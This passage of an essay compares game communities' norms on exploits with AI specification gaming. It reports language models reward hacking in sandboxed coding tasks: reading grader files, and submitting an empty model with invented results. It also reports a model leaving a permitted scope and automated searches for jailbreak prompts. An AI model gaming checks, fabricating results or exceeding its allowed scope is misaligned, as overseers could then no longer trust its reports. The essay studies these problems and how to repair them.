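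Only the seam is strictly an exploit, because it is an unintended flaw in the track. It is also the part of the run that other players have least reason to resent, since everyone drives over the same road and a person could aim for the seam too. The drift helper doesn't exploit a flaw in the game, but a person who used one in an official record attempt would presumably be cheating. Where players draw the line between fair play and cheating therefore depends more on who or what is driving, and with what help, than on whether the trick relies on a flaw.

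### Dividing runs into categories

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, handle such differences by dividing runs into categories, as Cook, Charity and colleagues explain in *We Call This Controller Skip* (2025). An "Any%" run may reach the end of the game by any means, while a "100%" run usually must also complete most optional objectives. Super Mario 64 has separate categories for collecting 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. A "No Out Of Bounds" category forbids techniques that push the player outside the level's intended space.

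One person can invent a category, but it normally becomes official only after several runners want to compete in it. The community then negotiates what the category allows, and its decisions change over time. The same glitch can be a required skill in one category and forbidden in another. By this standard, the circling boat in CoastRunners could hold a record in a points category but not in a racing category.

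Speedrunners allow some drastic techniques. People who speedrun Resident Evil 7 open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Tool-assisted runs, in which a person works out the inputs in advance and software performs them with perfect timing, can go much further. One such run of Super Mario World writes new code into the console's memory and executes it. A developer who caught an AI agent doing this to its training environment would probably call it tampering. Speedrunners treat it as a feat because tool-assisted runs have their own category, so nobody has to compete against one with an ordinary controller. Players can also learn from these runs, and people can now perform some Super Mario Bros. tricks that runners once thought only software could.

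Trackmania players use similar divisions, though less consistently. Hall of Dreams compared an AI project called Linesight with human drivers on the track ESL-Hockolicious, using the category that excludes shortcuts. The AI's time of 54.06 seconds would have tied for 20th place there. On other tracks, a shortcut becomes part of the race. Sledziewski, in *Gamers Needed 13 Years to Find This Obvious Shortcut in Trackmania*, reports that Rollin's new route on the track D06 opened the way to new records. On D07, players spent years attempting a shortcut that most people thought impossible, in which the car crashes into a barrier and flies backwards over the finish line. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line* treated the eventual success as a triumph of collaboration.

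Some players build tracks around a bug. The creator of one map on Trackmania Exchange, a site where players share their tracks, used a glitch that throws the car across the map when it drifts through a gate that changes the car's type. The creator measured a speed of more than 1.4 billion km/h for a single frame, faster than light, and warned that the map would not work for long. Evidently, the developer doesn't have to preserve a glitch just because a category allows it.

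This system also covers AI drivers. Linesight's AI has beaten ten of twelve prestigious world records in the official campaign. Its developers label every run as tool-assisted, and its documentation forbids users to submit these runs to the official leaderboards. Tool-assisted runs have their own leaderboards, which players were keeping in a shared spreadsheet when *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable* appeared on a forum for such runs.

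The tool-assisted label doesn't fit Linesight perfectly. Cook and colleagues stress that people make tool-assisted runs by hand, without AI search, whereas Linesight's driver learned from its own attempts. But the label does keep machine times from displacing human ones, which is probably what most players care about.

### The players who slowed the game

In 2021 two members of the Trackmania community, Wirtual and donadigo, revealed that some of its fastest drivers had been slowing the game down. Someone who plays at half speed has twice as long to react. Players prove a record by submitting a replay file, which the game plays back at normal speed, so the driving looks genuine.

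But the file also stores every input. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games* reports that donadigo had written a tool to display those inputs, and that the inputs from a top player's run looked strangely jittery. The two investigators compared the player's livestreamed driving with runs the player had recorded offline, which contained an unnatural number of very rapid inputs. The investigation eventually implicated seven players.

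One of them admitted to having played at 40% to 80% of normal speed. In messages quoted in PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers*, this player described trying to beat a rival "with his own methods". Nadeo, the game's developer, then ran a cheat detector on 400,000 records from the previous 15 years. PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters* reports that Nadeo promised to remove the cheated records, most of which belonged to ten accounts, and said that more than 99% were fair.

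Donadigo also wrote TMInterface, which igntuL's team used to make its 23.10-second run. TMInterface can slow the game down, so the same operation is normal in one category and the basis of a scandal in another. The cheaters did wrong by presenting slowed-down driving as ordinary driving. Like the golfer who carries the ball, they secretly removed an obstacle that their rivals for the records had accepted.

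This is perhaps the best evidence for the view. A rule against glitches would have banned the D07 skip, which players celebrated, and allowed the slowed runs, which didn't need a flaw in the track. A rule against slowing the game would have penalized igntuL's team, who hid nothing. The players' own standard gives a sensible answer in all these cases.

This view also depends on honest labels. Trackmania's competitive scene ran largely on trust, and the cheating went on for more than a decade. The car-football game Rocket League had a comparable problem with an AI player called Nexto. According to *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League*, players developed Nexto as a training tool, and such bots usually contain code that keeps them out of competitive online matches. Someone modified Nexto to get round this restriction, which made it usable for cheating without changing its skill at the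 game.

### Turning manners into penalties

Trackmania drivers race only against the clock, so an AI driver can't ruin another driver's race by bumping into their car. In Gran Turismo, the cars share the track, and drivers expect one another to follow an etiquette that the written rules describe only vaguely. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony had to teach this etiquette to an AI driver called GT Sophy, as they describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

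Human judges called stewards normally decide who was at fault in a collision. They tolerate a small amount of accidental contact and consider the context, such as how the contact affected the other car's race. The game signaled to GT Sophy that a collision had occurred but not whether it deserved a penalty. The team tried several ways to calculate blame automatically. As the calculations became more detailed, the stewards and test drivers found the resulting AI much too aggressive.

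The researchers then settled for a cruder method. They penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for collisions that stewards would probably condemn. For hitting a car from behind, the extra penalty grew with the square of the difference in velocity, so a bump at 20 km/h faster than the car ahead drew four times the extra penalty of one at 10 km/h faster. On the fast Sarthe track, raising the general collision penalty made the AI drive timidly, so the team instead added a separate penalty for "unsporting" collisions, such as sideswiping another car on a straight.

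The team also had to prevent an exploit of the reward for overtaking. GT Sophy gained reward in proportion to the ground it made up on nearby opponents. With that rule alone, it could have collected more reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car. The team therefore made the reward symmetric, subtracting as much for lost ground as it added for the same ground gained. The gains and losses then cancel in much the same way as in Ng's theorem.

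People still chose among versions of the AI after the team had written the penalties. A committee looked at test scores, plots and videos to find versions that were both competitive and well behaved. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and their subjective reports counted in the final decision. In July 2021, GT Sophy's racing team lost 86 to 70 to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. After further training and changes, it won the October rematch 104 to 52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

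The drivers had no such complaints about GT Sophy's unfamiliar racing lines. Igor Fraga, who raced against its times in July, said it carried more speed into corners on a line people had never realised was possible. Players could soon race GT Sophy themselves, according to a February 2023 editor's note on Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022).

So an ethos can guide training even when nobody can write it down exactly, but this takes considerable work. The general collision penalty was stricter than the etiquette it stood in for, and people who knew the etiquette had to keep checking the result. A penalty is also weaker than a rule. GT Sophy's reward was a weighted sum, so a collision could still increase the total if it gained more reward than the penalty subtracted.

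### Where there is no community

The obvious objection is that most AI training has no equivalent of the Trackmania community. Programs that sort invoices, for example, have no competitions and no forum where people have spent 15 years arguing about which shortcuts to allow. The view relies on a community's ethos to decide, so it can't be applied where no ethos exists.

A defender of this view can suggest writing the rules in advance. Cook and colleagues do something like this when they propose a speedrunning competition for AI agents. They note that an entrant could submit an agent that replays a prepared tool-assisted run. To discourage this, they suggest changing the game slightly between runs, or holding the final on a variant that the entrants have never seen. The organisers could set these rules before there was any community of AI speedrunners to consult, but competitors could still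 read and dispute them, or decline to enter. A developer who privately decides which loopholes an invoice program may use has only a preference. If that counts as a rule, this view is hard to distinguish from the view that the designer's intent decides.

Another option is to adopt the ethos of people who already do the work. Programmers have fairly settled opinions about a colleague who deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and a developer could hold a coding agent to the same standard. This is a good answer for established kinds of work, but it is less useful when a system produces something no person has made before, or when the professionals disagree as much as Consalvo's players did.

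The philosopher Robert Simon and other critics of D'Agostino's approach also object to the ethos itself. They argue that if fair play is whatever players accept, a corrupt practice becomes fair once it is common enough. If nearly all the top Trackmania drivers had slowed their games and known that their rivals did too, defenders of the view would have had trouble explaining what was wrong. They could reply that the drivers would then have been competing in a new category. That reply is reasonable for a racing game, where the drivers would mostly have been wasting their own time.

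The view that the rules decide works less well outside games, because Suits defines playing a game as voluntary. Trackmania players choose to race, and a bad rule mostly hurts people who made that choice and can leave. Patients whose appointments depend on a scheduling program have not agreed to let its developers count exploiting a loophole as good play.

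## The view that exploits should be sought out in order to fix them

Some engineers argue that developers should set a system to hunt for exploits in AI training and then fix whatever it finds. They see an exploit found on purpose as a bug report. In the same way, a software tester looks for loopholes in a patient scheduling program so that the developer can close them before any patient depends on it.

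### Free energy and far-off moves

Lehman and colleagues call finding and fixing exploits by accident "unintended debugging". An evolutionary search amplifies small flaws in a simulator, which lets researchers notice and repair faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Karl Sims's swimming creatures, which gained energy by twitching small body parts, did this with a flaw in the arithmetic. The simulator first used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in small steps of time. At each step, the computer assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant until the next one:

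x′ = x + hv

v′ = v + ha

Here *x* is position, *v* is speed, *a* is acceleration and *h* is the length of the step. The assumption causes little error if a body moves slowly, but if the body swings rapidly back and forth, its acceleration changes a lot within one step and the errors add up.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how quickly. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x, where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. Its energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and ought to stay constant. But putting the two formulas into that expression gives

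v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². Suppose that a step lasts 0.01 seconds. A weight with an ω of 1, which takes about six seconds to swing back and forth, gains roughly 1% in energy per second. A weight with an ω of 20 swings about three times a second and gains 4% at every step. After one second, or 100 steps, it has about 50 times the energy it started with. These numbers are invented, and drag from the simulated water would have used up some of the gain, but they show why fast twitching paid.

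A more sophisticated method of choosing the step length can create another loophole. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them out sent the robots vibrating across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, changed how the step length was calculated and added damping on contact with the ground.

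A loophole can also be in someone else's program. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately requesting a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Letting an opponent's move determine how much memory a program reserves is a serious bug, and the students who entered those programs would presumably have wanted to know about it before the contest.

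The same year, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt later developed theories about deliberately using evolution to test software, and this work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

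### Opponents trained to expose weaknesses

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a system whose training included a search for exploits. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and fight in real time. An agent that learns only by playing against itself can cycle between strategies, like someone switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A person who wants to improve might instead ask friends to practise strategies that expose the person's flaws, even if the friends aren't good against anyone else.

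AlphaStar's developers trained agents to act as those friends. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents and looked for ways to beat them. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

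Once a main exploiter had learned to beat the main agent, a copy of the exploiter joined the pool of opponents, and the next version of the main agent trained against it, as *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) explains. The developers could then reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players, and let it look for another way to win. The main agent played most often against the opponents that beat it most often. For example, if three old opponents beat it in 60%, 30% and 10% of their games, it would play them in the ratio 6:3:1. As it learned to counter the first opponent's strategy, it would play that opponent less often.

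To an exploiter, the main agent is part of the environment, so a blind spot in the main agent's play is much like a hole in a simulator's floor. But the main agent learns to fix its blind spot rather than being edited by hand.

In a smaller experiment with one map and one pairing of races, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters helped. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540 on the Elo rating scale, which is also used in chess. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. With that 284-point gap, agents trained with both kinds of exploiter should beat agents trained with neither about 84% of the time. After 44 days of training, the full system ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

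The main exploiters' performance fell as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit, but it could also have meant that the exploiters were failing to keep up, and a weak exploiter's failure to find flaws is poor evidence that none exist. Exploiters did fall behind in *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce the method. One full-length training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. With shorter periods, they were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse over time.

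AlphaStar's developers had better evidence, because the main agents also improved against opponents that had trained outside the league on human strategies. But AlphaStar's opponents in the public matches didn't know whom they were playing, so they couldn't study it and return with a counter-strategy. The matches did not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

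### Testing games before players do

Game studios have a reason to find exploits before their customers do. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Wuji, a 2019 system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, found three previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent test at Electronic Arts. They wanted to find reliable ways to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Their agent controlled a forward with the actions available on a game controller and could act only once every five frames, so that people could copy whatever it found.

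Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two weaknesses in the goalkeeper. In 20 separate runs, nine agents learned a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 learned a backhand from the right. A developer would have had to fix the goalkeeper's response to those shots before the agents were likely to find another weakness.

The researchers therefore trained agents one after another and changed the reward each time. An agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had found the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. Training ten agents took 14 hours on a single PC, and training 30 took 48 hours. Of the 30 agents, 19 found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. When the team first showed the game's developers results from this method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

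This shows that the method can reproduce skilled testers' work, but not that it can find exploits they have missed. The six exploits were still in the game because the researchers had used an outdated version. The agents did surprise the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. This exposed a bug in the search, which had recorded strategies only when the agent shot the puck.

People also had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. The software could not confirm that an exploit had been fixed, because two runs with different random starting points found partly different strategies, and an exploit might be missing from the second run by chance. Fuchs and colleagues say testers still have to act out the old exploit to check that it no longer works.

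Planting bugs for a search to find is one way to estimate how much the search misses. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, did this at Riot Games with language models that played an unreleased role-playing game and reported problems. Most of the planted bugs were ordinary faults, such as an objective that the player could not reach, rather than exploits. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs, missing about a third. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and a separate model with access to the game's code confirmed 98.5% of Astra's reports.

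### Loopholes in coding tasks

Developers increasingly train language models on tasks in which a model runs commands or writes code and another program checks the result. A developer who runs a search like the one in *Terminal Wrench* can repair or discard the faulty tasks before training a model on them.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often models use loopholes when nobody asks them to, and how much repairs help. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python but no internet access. The four families of tasks were processing data and training a model on it, tracing faults in log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Each family had six steps, which the models did either separately or in chains where later steps depended on earlier ones. Thaman instructed the models to complete the tasks and did not mention cheating or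 monitoring.

The tasks could be done honestly, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts. Thaman says the benchmark followed common practice, with grading scripts and extra files within the model's reach, and added no artificial weaknesses. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead used two calls to copy the numbers from a file meant for the grader. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

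A grader outside the sandbox recomputed each answer. A separate set of rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the scoring code, forging intermediate files and reading the grader's data. A run could therefore produce a correct answer and still count as an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

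The 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, exploited the tasks at very different rates:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
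| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and went through the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

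This is strong evidence that the later training made a difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the rest of the later training differed too. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. R1-Zero also had the higher rate in all four families of tasks, though the figures for each family are harder to interpret. V3's reported rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%, but the paper describes only about 60 separately scored steps per family, so a single exploit would have produced a rate above 1%.

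Thaman then repaired the environment in four ways. The average exploit rate across all models and tasks had been 6.5%. Moving the grader out of the models' reach and making it reject malformed answers reduced this to 3.8%. Each of the other repairs was also tested alone: removing files that the task didn't require reduced the rate to 4.1%, checking each step to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate outputs to 5.2%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%, slightly lower than the rate of about 1.3% expected if each repair had cut exploits by the same proportion as it did alone. The models completed 82.8% of tasks in the repaired environment and 83.2% in the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

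This is probably the best evidence for seeking exploits out. Fairly simple repairs removed nearly 90% of the exploits, and the models did about as well at the actual work.

But a search on easy tasks can underestimate how often models use exploits. The harder versions had the same loopholes but required about twice as much honest work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. No model's exploit rate fell on the harder versions. Chance could explain the increase for either Claude 4.5 model alone, but not the pattern across all 13 models.

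The benchmark also tested finished models, but a model still in training can learn to use the loopholes that remain. If a developer ran 100,000 rollouts in an environment with an exploit rate of 0.8%, about 800 would contain exploits. Training would reinforce any that scored well, and the rate could rise again. The developer would therefore have to keep looking for exploits during training.

### When the search fools its own judge

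A search for exploits needs an evaluator to decide what counts as an exploit, and the search can exploit that evaluator too. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. They used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the elbow-walking robot, to fill a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. One language model rewrote an existing prompt to fit a different cell, and the target model answered the new prompt.

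In the first version, a classifier judged the target's answers by estimating the probability that each was unsafe, and the search tried to maximize that probability. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work.

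Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison, in which a language model looked at the answers to two prompts and chose the more unsafe one. It repeated the comparison several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decided which prompt stayed in the archive. The researchers give two reasons. Language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare answers than when they grade them one at a time. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher.

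The team also checked the final archives with judges whose verdicts the search had not tried to maximise. GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts successful against two of Meta's Llama models. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 83% agreement among the people themselves. Without such a check, a developer could spend weeks on false alarms while real loopholes stayed open. The same caution applies when developers have a model judge penalise exploits during training instead of repairing the environment.

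### Keeping the hunt separate from the product

The case for seeking out exploits depends on keeping the model that finds them separate from the model that people will use. AlphaStar's exploiters were separate networks, and the agents that played the public were rewarded for winning against everyone. A developer that rewards the model it plans to release for every loophole found is training that model to hack, and the habit may spread to other behaviour. This problem didn't arise with the AI testers at Riot because Maniar and Banatt gave the models instructions without training them.

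The model that searches for exploits is hard to keep separate from the model it protects, because it has to be about as capable. The obvious candidate is a copy of the protected model, which can work only if the developer discards the copy afterwards, or at least never releases it or builds on it.

Somebody also has to act on the findings. Anyone who obtains a list of open loopholes can use them, which is why Fuchs and colleagues did not reveal which of their hockey strategies were exploits. If a developer finds a loophole in a coding task and trains on the task anyway, the model may find it too, and the search will have achieved nothing. A developer who can't repair a task can leave it out, but then the model misses whatever it would have learned from it.

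Patching everything would also be a mistake, because some odd behaviour is worth keeping, such as that of the robots that spun towards a light. A person still has to decide whether each reported behaviour is a bug.

Finally, the developer has to keep records of successful exploits from becoming examples for a later model to imitate. This could easily happen by accident, because developers often select high-scoring attempts as training examples, and a successful exploit has a high score. Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some of them. Among the models in Thaman's benchmark that showed their reasoning, 28% of exploits came with no explicit rationale, and the rationales for the rest often sounded like ordinary efficiency. Labeling the records during the search is much easier, because the developer knows then which ones are exploits.

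Developers can keep the records of exploits. AlphaStar's main agents learned from games full of exploits, but they earned reward for beating the exploiter. Samvelyan and colleagues made models safer by training them on data from their search for attacks. A model trained on an attack learns to refuse if the attack is followed by a refusal, and to comply if it is followed by the unsafe answer. Once the records are public, their original owner can't control which of these another developer's model learns. Thaman plans to release the agents' logs so that others can check the results, and to restrict access to parts of the grader and the hidden test data.

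## The view that the designer's intent decides

A common view in AI safety research is that the designer's intent determines whether an exploit should be fixed. A reward function is only an attempt to write down that intent, so a system that scores well while defeating the purpose of the task has failed, however clever its method. On this view, the developer should remove the exploit.

Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying someone else's homework. A teacher gives marks for correct answers because students usually have to learn the material to produce them. A student who copies can give the same answers without learning anything, so a teacher would not consider copying a new way to learn.

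Writing the task down more carefully helps only up to a point. For the robot arm that flipped a block instead of stacking it, Krakovna and colleagues list what a fuller description would need. The red block's top face would have to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face would have to line up with the top of the blue block. Nobody would tell a person this, because people already know what stacking is. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine a traffic management system whose designer has assumed, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. The designer can't forbid the system from using such holes if the possibility never came to mind.

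Defenders of this view therefore see a missing rule as an oversight, not as the opportunity Trackmania players might see. Their case is strongest when somebody depends on the result. The physicists with the tokamak, for example, wanted both a stable plasma and a machine that would keep working afterward.

### Hide-and-seek

Researchers at OpenAI patched one exploit in an experiment and published another as a main result. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

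Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp, because the researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would lead them to use objects as tools.

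Dharna and colleagues write that the arena had no boundary in the earliest versions, and that hiders always won by grabbing a wall, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and running backwards forever. But the technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's results, says hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only in rare cases. OpenAI's team enclosed the arena and gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider gains 2 points a step by staying hidden instead of being seen, so if the penalty applies at every step, running away loses more reward than it gains.

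The agents began by running and chasing. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp up to a fort and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders were using their head start to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

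After 380 million games in total, the seekers found a use for the locked ramps. They brought a box to the edge of the arena, climbed a ramp, got onto the box and rode it to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move even when they weren't standing on the ground, and if an agent was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too. After 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the hiders learned to lock every box before they built their fort.

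The agents also exploited the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Hiders found they could push a ramp through the wall and out of the arena by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle. Seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a correctly angled ramp.

Baker and colleagues left box surfing in and presented it as the fifth of six stages. OpenAI showed the two ramp tricks as surprising behaviours. In a simpler version of the arena, the team penalised agents for taking objects outside, but for the main arena they describe a penalty only for agents that went outside themselves.

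The experiment was meant to produce new strategies through competition, which probably explains why the researchers treated running away and box surfing so differently. The seekers could not counter a hider who ran forever, so the competition would have stopped. Box surfing kept the competition going because the hiders found a way to counter it.

Pushing ramps through the wall is more like running away. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, as Quanta Magazine notes, and the main arena had only two ramps. If the hiders had thrown out both in every game, the seekers could never have learned to surf. Given what the team wanted, they had more reason to patch this exploit than any other they seem to have left in.

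### Why stronger search makes this harder

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can exploit a smaller mistake in the specification. An algorithm that simply makes more attempts is also more likely to find a rare loophole.

Suppose that one attempt in a million stumbles on a certain loophole. The chance of finding it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

which is about 1% for 10,000 attempts and more than 99.99% for 10 million. A designer who tested the environment with the smaller search would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

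A more capable agent can also reach loopholes that a weaker one wouldn't survive long enough to find. This seems to have happened with the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) put its success rate at about 30%, lower than the 40% that Dharna and colleagues give. The agent had to stay alive for thousands of turns before it met a yellow mould. After eating the mould, it had to survive next to another monster without fighting back until that monster happened to look like the Oracle. This had to happen before the hallucination wore off.

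Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent on a weighted sum of two rewards:

r = α₁·r_int + α₂·r_task

Here *r_task* is 50 points for finding the Oracle, and *r_int* is a reward learned from comparisons of pairs of game messages by Llama 2, a language model. An agent trained on *r_task* alone didn't find the trick.

The learned reward looked harmless by itself, and in some ways better than the game's own score. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99% of games, compared with 33% for agents trained only on the learned reward. When the two rewards were combined, the agent learned to survive from the learned reward, and the task reward reinforced using that ability to exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". A designer who had checked each reward separately could easily have approved both.

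Agents also reached the goal much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 13-billion and 7-billion versions. But when the researchers reworded the model's prompt with nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. A stronger search makes an exploit easier to find, but whether the trained agent uses it can depend on details that no designer would consider part of the task.

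The researchers then made a version of the task that counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Their method still worked, though less often. This is a good practical argument for patching, because the patched task measured the skill the original was meant to test.

### Enforcing intent in a large training run

The AI company Reflection applied this view on a large scale when it trained Beam, its first model with publicly downloadable weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers four weeks of reinforcement learning and more than 100 million rollouts. The company collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million. By its standard, a task should give reward "only when the task is truly solved".

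In many of the programming tasks, the model had to reproduce a change that somebody had already made to a real software project. Reflection deleted the later history of the project and any leftover files that could reveal the solution. It graded the submitted code in a separate environment, so the model couldn't influence the result by tampering with the machine it had worked on. If the code passed the tests, another model checked both for signs of reward hacking, and a successful hack earned zero.

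Giving a hack zero reward can be enough to discourage it if training compares attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts: two honest solutions, two hacks and four failures. Training reinforces attempts that score above the average and discourages those that score below it. If hacks earn the full reward of 1, the average is 0.5 and each hack is 0.5 above it. If hacks earn nothing, the average falls to 0.25 and each hack is 0.25 below it. But if none of the eight attempts is an honest solution, they all earn zero, and training does nothing to discourage the hacks.

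Reflection also tried to remove hackable tasks before training. For command-line tasks, it gave an adversarial agent a list of known hacks and discarded every task the agent managed to cheat on. It dropped tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, since some were probably impossible. When a new hack turned up during training, Reflection removed the affected tasks.

Office work was harder to score because a report or spreadsheet has no simple test, so Reflection used a judge with a list of weighted criteria. To find weaknesses in the criteria, Reflection had attackers try to earn credit without doing the job, then gave their work to two judges. One checked the work against the criteria, and the other checked whether it achieved its professional purpose. A disagreement suggested that the criteria had a loophole. During training, a further judge gave zero reward even for attempts at a shortcut.

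The security company Gray Swan later tested Beam on tasks that it could finish either honestly or by breaking a stated rule. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within the permitted scope in all five runs when it could solve the exercise there, but left the scope in four out of five runs when that was the only way to finish. The samples are small, and the test can't measure how much Beam's safeguards helped because it had no version of Beam trained without them for comparison. Beam may have left the scope because a model trained mostly on solvable tasks gets little practice at giving up.

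### Wanting the result after seeing it

One objection is that designers often don't know what they want until they see it. OpenAI's Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that his team hadn't expected box surfing, but that "it was exciting when it did" happen. OpenAI also wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Baker and colleagues present surfing as part of a progression towards sophisticated tool use, but list it at the end of the same paper among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid.

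Baker and colleagues had a similar surprise in a game in which hiders had to protect food from seekers. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers called this extremely efficient and effective. If they had disliked it, they could just as easily have called it a loophole in the head start.

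A defender can reply that an expectation is different from a purpose. Mario Krenn expected at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but a state with ten still served the purpose of the search. In the food game, the researchers expected a fort, but their purpose was to find out whether competition would produce complex behaviour, and it did.

This reply works for most welcome surprises, but it doesn't settle what to do about box surfing. The team wanted both strategies they hadn't thought of and behaviour that made physical sense. Surfing gave them the first but not the second, and appealing to intent doesn't determine which should count for more.

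Designers can at least write down their purpose before they look at the results. Reflection did something like this when it checked its programming tests. The model that looked for gaps in a test had to record what the task required before it could see the hidden tests. Designers may still change their minds, but then they have to change what they say the score measures. If Klissarov and colleagues had decided that they liked the hallucinating agent, they could have kept it, but they would have had to stop describing the 30% as a success rate for reaching the Oracle.

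### Losing valid surprises

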